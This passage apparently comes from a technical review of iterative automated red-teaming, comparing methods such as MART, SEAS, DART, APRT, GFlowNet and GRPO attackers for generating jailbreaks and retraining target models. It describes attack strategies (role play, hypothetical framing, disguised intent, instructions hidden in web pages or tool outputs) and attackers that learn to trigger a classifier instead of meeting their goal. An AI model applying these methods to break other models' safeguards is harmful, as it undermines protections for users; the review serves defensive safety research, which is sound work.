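The later rounds of MTSA contributed 30–43% of the gain on these tests. The later rounds of SEAS on Llama 3 contributed 26% of the gain on the SEAS test set and almost nothing on Anthropic's prompts, where the first round had already brought the ASR below 4%.

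Those prompts were too easy to show the effect of the later rounds. Against the stronger prompts of attacker 2, the ASR was 90.6% for target 1, 51.5% for target 2 and 24.9% for target 3. Only target 3 had trained on that attacker's prompts, so the drop from target 1 to target 2 reflects better resistance to attacks that neither had seen. A developer who looked only at the public test sets would have stopped after one round and kept target 1.

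SEAS also includes a control that most loops lack. Diao and colleagues trained the original target once on the data from all three rounds, with the same settings. On every safety test, this single-pass model did much worse than the round-three target, and worse even than the round-one target, which had seen far less data. Training in sequence clearly helped here. But the single-pass model learned from answers written by later versions of the target, some of which it may have been unlikely to give itself, so the test doesn't show that a single pass over suitable data would fail. Guo and colleagues ran no equivalent control.

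Neither SEAS nor MTSA stopped iterating because of an experimental result. Guo and colleagues set the number of MTSA rounds at three in advance. They name the time needed to simulate conversations as a limitation, and by their token counts MTSA uses about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone. They report 17% because they divided the difference by the larger total. Diao and colleagues say that more rounds could improve the SEAS target model and leave this for future work.

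The two SEAS runs would have met different obstacles in a fourth round. The Llama 3 run had plenty of material, because three-quarters of the attacker's latest attempts still worked. On Qwen2.5, an ASR of 1.1% over 125,000 answers means about 1,400 unsafe answers, which is too few for each of the usual 2,000 pairs to have a different one. MART had similarly run short of training data.

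## Pipelines that raise attack difficulty in stages

MART and SEAS have no explicit schedule for attack difficulty. Each round uses whatever the attacker can write, so the loop may run short of successful attacks, as MART did, or end with an attacker that has outpaced the target, as the SEAS run on Llama 3 did. Other loops follow a curriculum, starting with attacks that easily succeed against the current target and introducing harder ones as it improves.

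The argument for raising attack difficulty in stages is that models learn little when attacks almost always fail or almost always succeed. If every attack fails, the attacker has no successes to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), attackers trained directly against a strong target never succeeded, while attackers trained against progressively stronger targets did, unless the step up was too large. If nearly every attack succeeds, the target has few safe answers of its own to learn from, as happened in SEAS.

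Published systems set the difficulty in three main ways:

- They return to the target's past failures. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a pool of failed cases that the system replays by priority, so that frequent but minor failures don't crowd out rare, high-risk ones. A case leaves the pool once the model handles it well enough.
- They choose borderline cases, either attacks that work only some of the time or answers that score near the judge's cutoff. MART does the reverse and leaves borderline answers out.
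- They close off old attacks so that the attacker has to find new ones. In *Active Attacks* (2025), the target goes through safety fine-tuning at regular intervals, which removes the easy successes, and the attacker restarts from its initial parameters each time.

### DART: training on attacks the target barely resists

*Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that trains only an attacker. The paper's first version, from July 2024, had a different title and instead described Deep Adversarial Automated Red Teaming (DART), a loop that updates both the attacker and the target in every round.

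DART tracks how much its attacker repeats itself. After each round, it computes the average BLEU score between the new attacks and everything in the attacker's accumulated training set. BLEU, originally designed to grade machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A high average means that the attacker is rewriting old attacks, so DART uses the score, together with the target's responses, to steer the attacker towards different ones. Because the comparison covers all earlier rounds, an attacker can't look varied just by alternating between two old themes. But BLEU compares wording, so an attacker could pass the check by using the same trick in new words.

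DART trains the target only on attacks that the target resisted exactly once in several tries. These are the hardest attacks for which it can still produce a safe answer. The target would learn little from attacks it always resists, and attacks it never resists provide no safe answer of its own to learn from.

Suppose the target gets five tries and an attack succeeds with probability p on each. The chance of exactly one safe answer, as DART's rule requires, is 5p⁴(1 − p). That is 41% for an attack that works 80% of the time, 16% for one that works half the time, and less than 0.1% for one that works 10% of the time. DART's rule therefore favours harder attacks than SEAS does, since SEAS most often gets a pair from attacks that work half the time. The difficulty also adjusts as the target improves, because an attack that used to work 80% of the time may work only 10% of the time and drop out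 of the training data.

The rule is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose that an attack always works and the judge wrongly labels one harmful answer in ten as safe. With five tries, the chance that the judge labels exactly one answer as safe is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%. The target would then appear to have resisted the attack once, and the "safe" answer would be harmful. MART is vulnerable to the same mistake, but DART is more exposed because it looks for rare safe answers, which are more likely to be judging errors than common ones.

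Jiang and colleagues had people rate the final target model's answers to Anthropic's red-teaming prompts. DART cut the share of violations by about 53%, from 34.3% for the instruction-tuned starting model to 16%, while their re-run of MART ended at 20%. They show results for individual rounds only in charts, so it is hard to tell how much of DART's reduction came after the first round. The starting rate is nearly three times the one in the original MART experiment, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

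The DART ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system) test the variety check, data selection and the effect of freezing a model. They can show whether parts of DART help, but none gives the target the same attacks in random order, so they can't separate the effect of rising difficulty from the effect of better-chosen data.

### APRT: a stronger attacker against a fixed target

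The later version, Automated Progressive Red Teaming (APRT), keeps DART's interest in borderline cases but never retrains the target. It therefore measures and exploits weaknesses without fixing them. It has three modules:

- The Intention Expanding model turns a collection of openly malicious prompts into a larger and more varied set. Its parameters stay fixed throughout.
- The Evil Maker filters that set. It removes prompts that overlap too much with the originals, again judged by BLEU, and prompts that don't draw an unsafe and helpful answer from the target.
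- The Intention Hiding model rewrites the remaining prompts so that their purpose is less obvious. It is the only module that trains between rounds.

Two of these modules treat similar wording in opposite ways. Jiang and colleagues trained the Intention Expanding model on 10,000 pairs of prompts with similar wording but different meanings, but the Evil Maker then discards prompts whose wording is too similar.

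In each round, the Intention Hiding model tries several times to disguise each prompt, and the target answers each attempt. If many attempts succeed, the prompt is too easy and the system leaves it out of the training data. If only a few succeed, the system adds one of the successes. This is the mirror image of DART's rule for the target, because the attacker trains on prompts it can disguise only some of the time. New examples join those from earlier rounds, and training stops when the attacker's results start to decline steadily.

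#### An attack counts only if the answer is useful

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the usual ASR, which they had computed by counting every answer without certain phrases, such as apologies, as a successful attack. Their attack effectiveness rate (AER) counts an attack only if one model scores the answer as unsafe and another scores it as helpful. The table compares both measures with human ratings of APRT's attacks.

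| Target | ASR by refusal phrases | AER | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 37.5% | 74.6% | 70% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 47.5% | 49.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5% | 56.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 46% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.3% | 25% | 39% |

AER was closer than ASR to the human ratings on four of the five targets. Phrase matching underestimated the success of attacks on Vicuna, probably because some harmful answers contained words on the list, such as "illegal". It can also greatly overestimate success. When Jiang and colleagues tried GCG on GPT-4o, the success rate was 38.8% by phrase matching, 0.6% by AER and 1% by human rating. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, AER missed more than a third of the successes that people found. The attacks on GPT-4o and Claude had already worked on open models.

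The number of useful rounds varied by target. The attacker made limited progress on Vicuna, which was already easy to attack. It stopped improving after one round against Llama 2-Chat but kept improving for several rounds against Llama 3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's weaknesses were more diverse and harder to find. After four rounds, however, the successful disguised prompts had begun to cluster. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacker had located the target's weak points, but it could equally mean that the attacker had begun to repeat itself.

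One ablation replaced APRT's selection rule with MART's practice of keeping any successful attack, up to the same maximum number of new examples, and APRT's rule worked better. This controls for the amount of data, but it compares selective with indiscriminate training of the attacker and doesn't test the order in which examples arrive. Jiang and colleagues also note that the scoring models become less accurate as attack prompts become more sophisticated. Labels may therefore become less reliable just as a curriculum's attacks become hard.

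### Lifelong Safety Alignment: starting from published attacks

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, start their curriculum with published attacks. Before the first round, GPT-4o extracted the strategies from ten papers on attacking language models and any accompanying code. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek then applied the strategies to a pool of 4,000 harmful requests. Wang and colleagues chose this model partly because it had received little safety training.

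The starting target was unusually hard to attack. It was a model known as RR, which other researchers had hardened with a method that changes the model's internal processing of harmful content. One round then worked like this:

1. The attacker reads the records of its failed attempts, analyses why they failed, and revises the strategy or proposes a new one. It makes eight attempts per request at first and one on each later pass.
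2. Two judge models, Llama Guard 3 and a larger general model, sort the attempts into successes and failures. Failed attempts join the record that the attacker reads on its next pass.
3. The attacker trains on its successes halfway through and again at the end. This phase ends after five passes or when the attacker has succeeded on 95% of the requests.
4. The target trains on the successful attacks paired with refusals from another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, plus 20,000 ordinary conversations.

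Wang and colleagues ran two rounds, each time retraining the target from its original version instead of the latest one to reduce forgetting. The curriculum therefore determines which attacks enter the data, but the target is trained on the collected attacks in one run rather than in stages. The same is true of the final target in *Active Attacks*.

| | Starting target | After round 1 | After round 2 |
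|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attacker's ASR | 55% | 4% | 7% |
| ASR after the attacker trains against this target | 73% | 9% | – |
| Six known kinds of attack, average ASR | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Five outside attacks, average ASR | 20.8% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| General ability, average accuracy | 56.2% | 56.1% | 56.3% |

(Wang and colleagues give 15.0% as the starting average for the six known attacks, but their six figures average 12.5%. They seem to have divided by five.)

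The first two rows use 100 requests that the attacker had not trained on. The attacker gets eight tries at each request and needs only one to succeed. If the tries were independent and equally likely to work, an ASR of 73% would mean that about 15% of individual attacks worked, and 7% would mean slightly under 1%. The target's first update reduced the ASR from 73% to 4%, and the second reduced it from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests.

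The attacks that Wang and colleagues call "unseen" are new, but they came from the loop's own attacker. The researchers also tested each version of the attacker on LAT, another hardened model that never trained in the loop. The ASR against LAT was 39% at the start, 57% after one round and 60% after two. Because LAT stayed fixed, these results suggest that the attacker improved much more in the first round than in the second.

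The strategies changed, which was the aim of the curriculum. In the first round, fiction and role play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks. In the second, they made up less than 5%, and the most common strategies were neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions. The attacker also came up with an approach that resembled published multi-turn attacks, although those attacks were not in the ten papers.

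The best evidence for the second round comes from the outside attacks. The starting target already resisted four of the five well. The fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, had an ASR of 100% against the starting target, 96% after one round and 38% after two. But the 100% comes from a rule-based check, while a language model judged that the starting target had resisted most of these attacks. Wang and colleagues also report that unreadable text had confused one of their judges. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the target learned to write ordinary refusals, which the rule-based check can detect, instead of garbled ones.

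The average score for general ability stayed stable, but scores on some tests fell. After two rounds, accuracy had dropped from 75.4% to 68.5% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 60.1% to 54.1% on a test of following instructions. Gains on other tests offset these losses, including a rise from 28.7% to 42.7% on a coding test. The target's rate of over-refusal is unknown because Wang and colleagues put XSTest, a test of over-refusal, into its training data.

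Their ablations concern the attacker. After a round of training, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached 8% against the starting target, while a reasoning model of the same size reached 52%. Training the 14-billion-parameter version on every successful strategy for a request gave 78%, compared with 66% for one strategy per request. These results show that a more capable attacker and more attack data both help. They don't isolate the effect of staged difficulty, which would require training on the same number of attacks collected from the original target alone.

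### Testing the order directly

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran the most direct test so far. They used DPO on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Other people had already removed the models' built-in safety training. They changed the order of the pairs but kept the data the same.

To measure difficulty, they let the starting model answer each prompt and converted its answer and the two answers in the pair into vectors that represent their meaning. The margin for a pair is

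m = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer.

If a model's answer scores 0.7 for similarity to the safe answer and 0.4 for the unsafe one, m is 0.3 and the pair is easy. If the scores are reversed, m is −0.3 and the pair is hard. "Easy" means something different in red-teaming loops, which begin with attacks that the target fails, whereas Kumar and colleagues begin with pairs that the model already handles fairly well.

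They compared five training schedules. One used a growing pool that starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a decreasing rate. After a fraction s of training, the easiest √s of the pairs are available (ignoring a tiny starting constant), so half are available a quarter of the way through and about 71% halfway through. Another split the data into three stages of rising difficulty and updated DPO's frozen reference copy between stages, much as SEAS does between rounds. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over three public test sets and three training runs.

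| Schedule | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool in each | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Every schedule that used difficulty beat random order. Extra data or training can't explain the gain, because the number of training steps was the same throughout, except that Yi trained for fewer steps under the combined schedule. The fixed order tests the effect of sequence most directly, and it accounts for about 4 of the 13.6 points between random order and the best schedule. The growing pool produced a larger gain, but it also changes how often the model sees each pair, since easy pairs are available for longer.

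The best schedule also reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by one to three points.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether ordering the training data well could make up for having less of it. With 75% of the data, their best schedule matched or beat random order with all of it on both models they tested. With 50%, it still did better on Llama 3 but did worse on Qwen3, where the rate of harmful answers on one test set was 53.3%, compared with 38.5% for random order. These results came from single training runs. On a different dataset about four times as large, half the data was enough for the best schedule to beat random order.

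This is good evidence that order matters in safety training, but it comes from a fixed dataset, not a loop in which the attacks change with the target. The experiment also lacks a hard-to-easy schedule and a schedule with three randomly filled stages. The second would show how much of the staged result comes from updating the reference copy. The curriculum also had much less to improve when Kumar and colleagues used the same models with their original safety training intact, because harmful answers were already rare. A developer whose target has been through several rounds is closer to this situation.

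*Learning to Attack and Defend* normally trains the attacker on single-turn attacks before training it jointly with the target in a loop. An ablation skipped this first stage. Averaged over three runs, the final target was less safe, with ASR rising sharply on two test sets, while its helpfulness hardly changed. All versions had the same 300 steps of joint training, so the attacker that skipped the first stage had less training in total. The ablation therefore shows that a prepared attacker trains the target better, but not whether the preparation helped because single-turn attacks are easier or because it added training.

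*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harder training examples are not always better, though it studies models that answer questions about images, not safety. Training on only the hardest examples lowered accuracy on one test by more than four points. Training on all the examples worked reasonably well, and a selection of balanced difficulty worked best. If the same holds for safety, a rule like DART's, which favours attacks that usually succeed, could benefit from including some that are easier to resist.

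## Reinforcement-learned attackers and the loss of attack variety

An attacker trained by RL with success as its only reward tends to find one attack that works and keep repeating it. DART's check on reused wording and the regular restarts in *Active Attacks* both address this problem.

Much of the loss of variety comes from the reward itself. Suppose an attacker can write prompt A, which works 60% of the time, or prompt B, which works 50% of the time. If it writes A with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so training favors dropping B even though B works nearly as often. If both worked equally often, every mixture would earn the same reward, but a chance run of early successes with A could still eliminate B, and nothing in the reward would bring it back.

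The loss of variety affects the next round because the attacker's successes become the target's training data. If 900 of 1,000 successful attacks use the same pretext, the target trains on 900 examples of that pretext and 100 of everything else. It may then resist its own attacker much better while its other weaknesses remain.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the target's ASR from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of attack prompts that people had shared online. The Microsoft researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller drop. AdvGame, an earlier loop that trains both models on preference pairs, cut the same starting model's ASR to 4.7% on HarmBench and 10.3% on the shared prompts. However, AdvGame's target also answered fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest (81.2%, against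 93.6%), so part of its advantage may be over-refusal.

### Adding a novelty bonus to the reward

The obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, use a reward of this form:

reward = success − β × drift + λ₀ × randomness + λ₁ × novelty₁ + λ₂ × novelty₂

Success is the judge's score for the target's reply. Drift measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting model, and limiting it keeps the prompts readable. The randomness term, usually called an entropy bonus, favours prompts that the attacker would rarely write. The two novelty terms compare a prompt with all the attacks written so far. One measures word overlap with BLEU, as DART does, and the other measures the cosine similarity of meaning vectors, which is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing. More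 overlap or similarity lowers the reward.

A simplified version, score = success − λ × similarity, shows how the bonus changes which prompt scores highest. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Success | Similarity to past attacks | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the usual trick | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.90** | 0.50 | −2.30 |
| B: a new trick | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | **0.60** | −0.10 |
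| C: an unrelated question that never works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Without the bonus, A scores highest. B overtakes it once λ exceeds ⅓, and the useless prompt C beats both once λ exceeds 3.5. The bonus also shrinks as the attacker repeats itself. If the attacker keeps writing B until its similarity to past attacks reaches 0.8, B's score at λ = 0.5 drops to 0.30 and the attacker has to look for a different attack. The randomness term, by contrast, does not depend on what the attacker has already written.

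### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong and colleagues trained a very small attacker, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, against several targets. When the task was to continue a movie review, their attacker drew toxic text about as often as an attacker trained with the ordinary reward, and its prompts were more varied. Against two instruction-following models, its prompts were more varied and more successful, probably because a wider search finds better attacks. They report these comparisons only in charts.

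They also tried simpler remedies. A heavier drift penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, as Perez and colleagues had also found, and sampling the attacker's words more randomly helped less than the novelty terms. The entropy bonus alone barely changed the results.

Their best-known result is that this tiny attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2-Chat 7B, for which Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a public test. The number is doubtful because it depends on an automated classifier. The four replies they print in their main results are odd but hardly toxic. In one, a user asks about being a doctor and the target replies that a language model can't become one. The classifier gives that reply a 94% probability of being toxic. An attacker rewarded for novelty can find new classifier errors as well as new weaknesses in the target.

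### OpenAI's generated goals and repeated attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits red-teaming into two steps. First, a language model writes a long list of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question that another model can use to check whether the target's reply achieved it. Then an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5 learns to achieve the goals against GPT-4 Turbo. The different goals give the attacks some variety before training starts.

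The attacker also gets several tries at each goal, five during training and ten in the tests. It sees its earlier tries and earns more if the next one is different. To keep the attacker from earning this bonus just by changing the subject, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each prompt's vector that reflects the goal and compare only what remains, which they call style. The full reward is

reward = success × similarity to a sample attack for the goal × difference from earlier tries × length factor.

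The sample attack keeps each prompt tied to its goal. The length factor discourages padding, which is an easy way to make two attacks look different. Because the terms are multiplied, a prompt that fails completely scores 0, however new it is. With the invented numbers above, A would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, B would score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and C would score 0.

The attackers were tested on 654 goals from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The table shows averages over ten tries and three training runs. An attack counts as successful if OpenAI's content classifier flags the reply. Higher variety scores mean more varied attacks.

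| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL, success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with Hong and colleagues' novelty terms | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several tries | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, several tries, style bonus | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

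RL that rewarded only success lost almost all variety in its attacks. The full method kept much more variety, but its success rate was 17 points lower. The novelty terms alone produced less variety and a lower success rate than the full method, and their success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points.

These success rates overstate how often the attackers achieved their goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies fulfilled the specific goal, success was 15% for the attacker with generated goals and a single try, and 3% for the attackers with several tries. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the content classifier by any means and ignored their goals. In a second task, the attackers hid instructions in web pages or tool outputs that the target reads. The goal check was the only measure of success there, so the attackers could not take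 this shortcut. Their success rates were 32% to 42%, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

Both papers study only the attacker. Neither team retrained a target model on the attacks, so their results show how to get more varied data but not how much safer that data makes a model.

### Refitting the attacker on filtered successes

MART's supervised attacker update gives every saved successful attack the same weight, while RL keeps shifting weight to whatever scores best at the moment. But supervised fine-tuning can only imitate the saved attacks, so those attacks have to be varied to begin with.

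Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, build such a collection with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Ordinary RL looks for the prompt with the highest reward, but a GFlowNet learns to write each prompt in proportion to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 4, 3 and 1, it should write them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. Training minimizes

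[log (Z × p(x) / R(x))]²,

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is its reward, and Z is an estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

The reward needs careful scaling. Lee and colleagues raise the judge's toxicity score to the power 1/β, then multiply it by a term that is higher for natural-sounding text. If two equally natural prompts score 0.9 and 0.7, the first earns about 1.3 times the reward of the second when β = 1. When β = 0.1 it earns about 12 times as much, so the attacker again writes mostly one prompt.

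They therefore add a second stage, in which they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original attacker on the sufficiently toxic and natural prompts that the GFlowNet wrote during training. Against Llama 2-Chat 7B, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second about two, while success-only RL took more than five days.

The next table shows the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply, according to Llama Guard, after the attacker was trained against Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The last two columns show the results of the same prompts on models not used in its training.

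| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, success only | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| RL with novelty terms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on public harmful prompts | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, then refit on filtered successes | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only attack success produced almost identical prompts suited to Gemma 2B. The prompts worked on none of the ten other models except Mistral's. Adding novelty terms to the reward never produced a working attack on Gemma. In a separate experiment it also produced none on Llama 2-Chat 7B, where Hong and colleagues counted 196 using a different judge. Lee and colleagues tested the novelty method as a baseline for their own, so they may have tuned it less.

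GFlowNets can also lose variety. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (*Stable-GFlowNet*, 2026) describe them as unstable and prone to collapse, especially when the judge's scores are noisy. Their method avoids estimating the normalizing constant Z by comparing prompts in pairs. This works because the ratio of two prompts' probabilities, p(x₁)/p(x₂), should equal the ratio of their rewards, R(x₁)/R(x₂), whatever Z is. The method also filters out noisy rewards and adds a term that steers the attacker away from gibberish.

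#### What varied attacks did for the target

Lee and colleagues also retrained the target. They took 1,024 prompts from each attacker, had Gemma 2B write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each set. The copy trained on the refitted attacker's prompts was the most resistant to attacks from the other RL methods. None of the other copies could withstand the refitted attacker. Scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

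This experiment is the most direct evidence here that a narrow attacker produces poor training data. It doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the attacks also differed in how well they worked. Training on prompts that never drew a toxic reply would teach the target little, even if the prompts were all different. The experiment also covers only one round.

The second stage also suits an iterative loop because, when the target changes, a developer can rescore the saved prompts on the new version, filter them, and refit the attacker without repeating the compute-intensive search. Lee and colleagues used this method to adapt an attacker from Gemma 2B to five other models, including a later release of Gemma 2B. The refitted attackers drew toxic replies much more often than the old attacker did.

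### Variety loss over twelve rounds

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that judges each attempt against others at the same task. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* follows what happens to variety under this method. An attack gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the update weights it by

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

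If 4 of the 16 attacks on one harmful behaviour succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The successes get the same advantage whether they are unrelated or near copies. If all 16 attacks succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero.

The study ran three separate loops of twelve rounds. Each round updated the attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, twice and the target, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, once with DPO. To measure variety, the researcher had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours outside its training set, converted them to vectors, and averaged the distances between attacks on the same behaviour. The researcher then divided the result by the same average for the untrained attacker, so a value of 0.75 means that the attacker lost a quarter of its original variety.

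| Variety retained | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Run 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Run 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

In two runs variety first rose well above 1, so a check after one or two updates would have missed the later loss. By the end, all three attackers had lost 37–39% of their variety. Over the same period, the success rate of their first attempt at each behaviour, measured against the untrained target, rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks with fictional or hypothetical framing made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

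Part of the measured loss of variety comes from length, since longer attacks tend to be closer together and attacks got longer in all three runs. Among attacks of similar length, variety is 0.68 to 0.72 at round 12, a loss of about 30%.

#### The stabilized update

The attacker's update included four safeguards:

- It divided each attack's loss by a fixed number instead of the attack's length, so that training did not favour long attacks.
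- It used at most 512 attacks and skipped the update if fewer than 64 carried any signal.
- The learning rate started low and rose over the first four steps.
- It limited how much the training could gain from changing the probability of any one word.

All 72 attacker updates in the three runs went through, and at most 2.9% of the test attacks at any checkpoint were unusable. The safeguards may have helped keep the attackers working, but every run used them, so how much they helped is unknown. They did not prevent the loss of variety or rule out sudden jumps. In later runs with the same safeguards, a few updates briefly moved the attacker very far from its starting model.

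### Did the target's updates cause the loss?

Retraining the target might close off attacks until only a few still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with three new runs of 24 attacker updates each. The co-trained run repeated the earlier setup, the frozen-target run kept the target unchanged, and the half-step run retrained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate.

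| | Co-trained | Frozen target | Half-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained after 12 attacker updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variety retained after 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| First update with variety below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Test attacks that succeeded, after 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Test attacks that succeeded, after 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

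The attacker lost variety even against a frozen target, so the loss did not require updates to the target. Tava concludes that the target's updates delayed the loss by about six attacker updates. That estimate compares only two runs. In the three earlier co-trained runs, variety first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, barely later than in the frozen-target run. Some delay is still plausible, because at update 12 the frozen-target run had less variety than any of the four co-trained runs.

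Each target update was also small, about 12 training steps. In the last four attacker updates, 57–65% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks still worked on the retrained target. A target that learned faster might affect the attacker differently.

Halving the learning rate mainly slowed training. At update 12, the attacker trained at the halved rate had kept all its variety but was much less successful. When 40% to 60% of its attacks worked, they were less varied than the co-trained attacker's at the same level of success.

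Tava traces the loss of variety to the success-only reward. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole were. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded. By the end of the co-trained run, 83–88% of training attacks opened with the same four words. Over the last six updates, those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had nearly abandoned alternatives that worked almost as well, as the arithmetic of A and B predicts.

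This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward. One automated judge decided which attacks succeeded, and it may simply have been biased toward certain kinds of reply.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tested two ways to increase variety by controlling the randomness of the attacker's word choices. An entropy bonus raised variety slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34 on a similar distance measure, but cut attack success from 84% to 73%. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. The other method, which rebalances each update to keep randomness steady, left variety and success unchanged. Both attackers still placed nearly every request in a similar harmless-looking scenario. The researchers conclude that a reward for variety has to compare strategies, since random word choice mostly changes the phrasing.

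### Choosing the attacker's update rule

RL that rewards only successful attacks is the best choice for finding out whether a target can be broken. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, GRPO training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 23% to 79% with single messages and from 59% to 90% over several turns. Repeating similar attacks does little harm here because one reliable attack is enough to prove a weakness.

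The evidence favours generating the target's training data with a varied search followed by supervised refitting of the attacker on filtered successes, as in Lee and colleagues' method. It is the only approach here whose attacks made a target more resistant to other attackers in a direct comparison, and refitting takes little enough compute to repeat in every round. The search matters as much as the refitting, because Tava's finding that successes are less varied than attempts suggests that an attacker like MART's would also narrow over time.

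Beutel and colleagues' reward suits a developer who needs attacks on many specific goals and has a reliable check for each one. Their method is much less useful when a general classifier also counts towards success, because the attacker can then satisfy the classifier without achieving the goal.

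## CHASE and FORK: repeated cycles measured checkpoint against checkpoint

In Tava's runs, the attacker succeeded more and more often while its attacks grew more alike. *CHASE*, from the University of New South Wales, shows another way a rising success rate can mislead. Over three cycles, the attacker got past the target's refusals more often each time, but the answers it got became less and less useful. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested every saved version (checkpoint) of their attacker against every checkpoint of their defence.

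### The CHASE attacker and target

The CHASE attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4, and the target starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The attacker receives a harmful request and rewords it so that the target will answer. It sees no example attacks and has to discover what works through GRPO, writing eight rewordings for each request. The reward is

reward = (1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × i,

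where r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise. The other terms run from 0 to 1: s is how specific the harmful answer is, c is how convincing it is, and i is how fully it meets the original request. As in Beutel and colleagues' reward, the terms multiply, so a detailed answer to a different, harmless question earns almost nothing.

The target trains in two stages, the first of which also uses GRPO. The reward is 0 for complying and 0.55 to 1 for refusing, with higher scores for refusals that give reasons and point the user to something safe. After this stage, the target refused 48% of the attacks that had previously worked every time. GRPO could not do much better because the target complied with nearly every attack and refused nearly every plain harmful request, which left few differences in reward to learn from.

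The second stage is SFT. The researchers sampled many answers to each attack and kept the best refusal, or had another model write one if the target never refused. They mixed these refusals with refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary questions, in three equal parts. They call this a one-to-one balance between harmful and harmless examples, but the mix has two harmful examples for every harmless one.

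In each later cycle, the attacker continues training against the newest target, and the target trains on the attacks that got through.

### What each cycle gained

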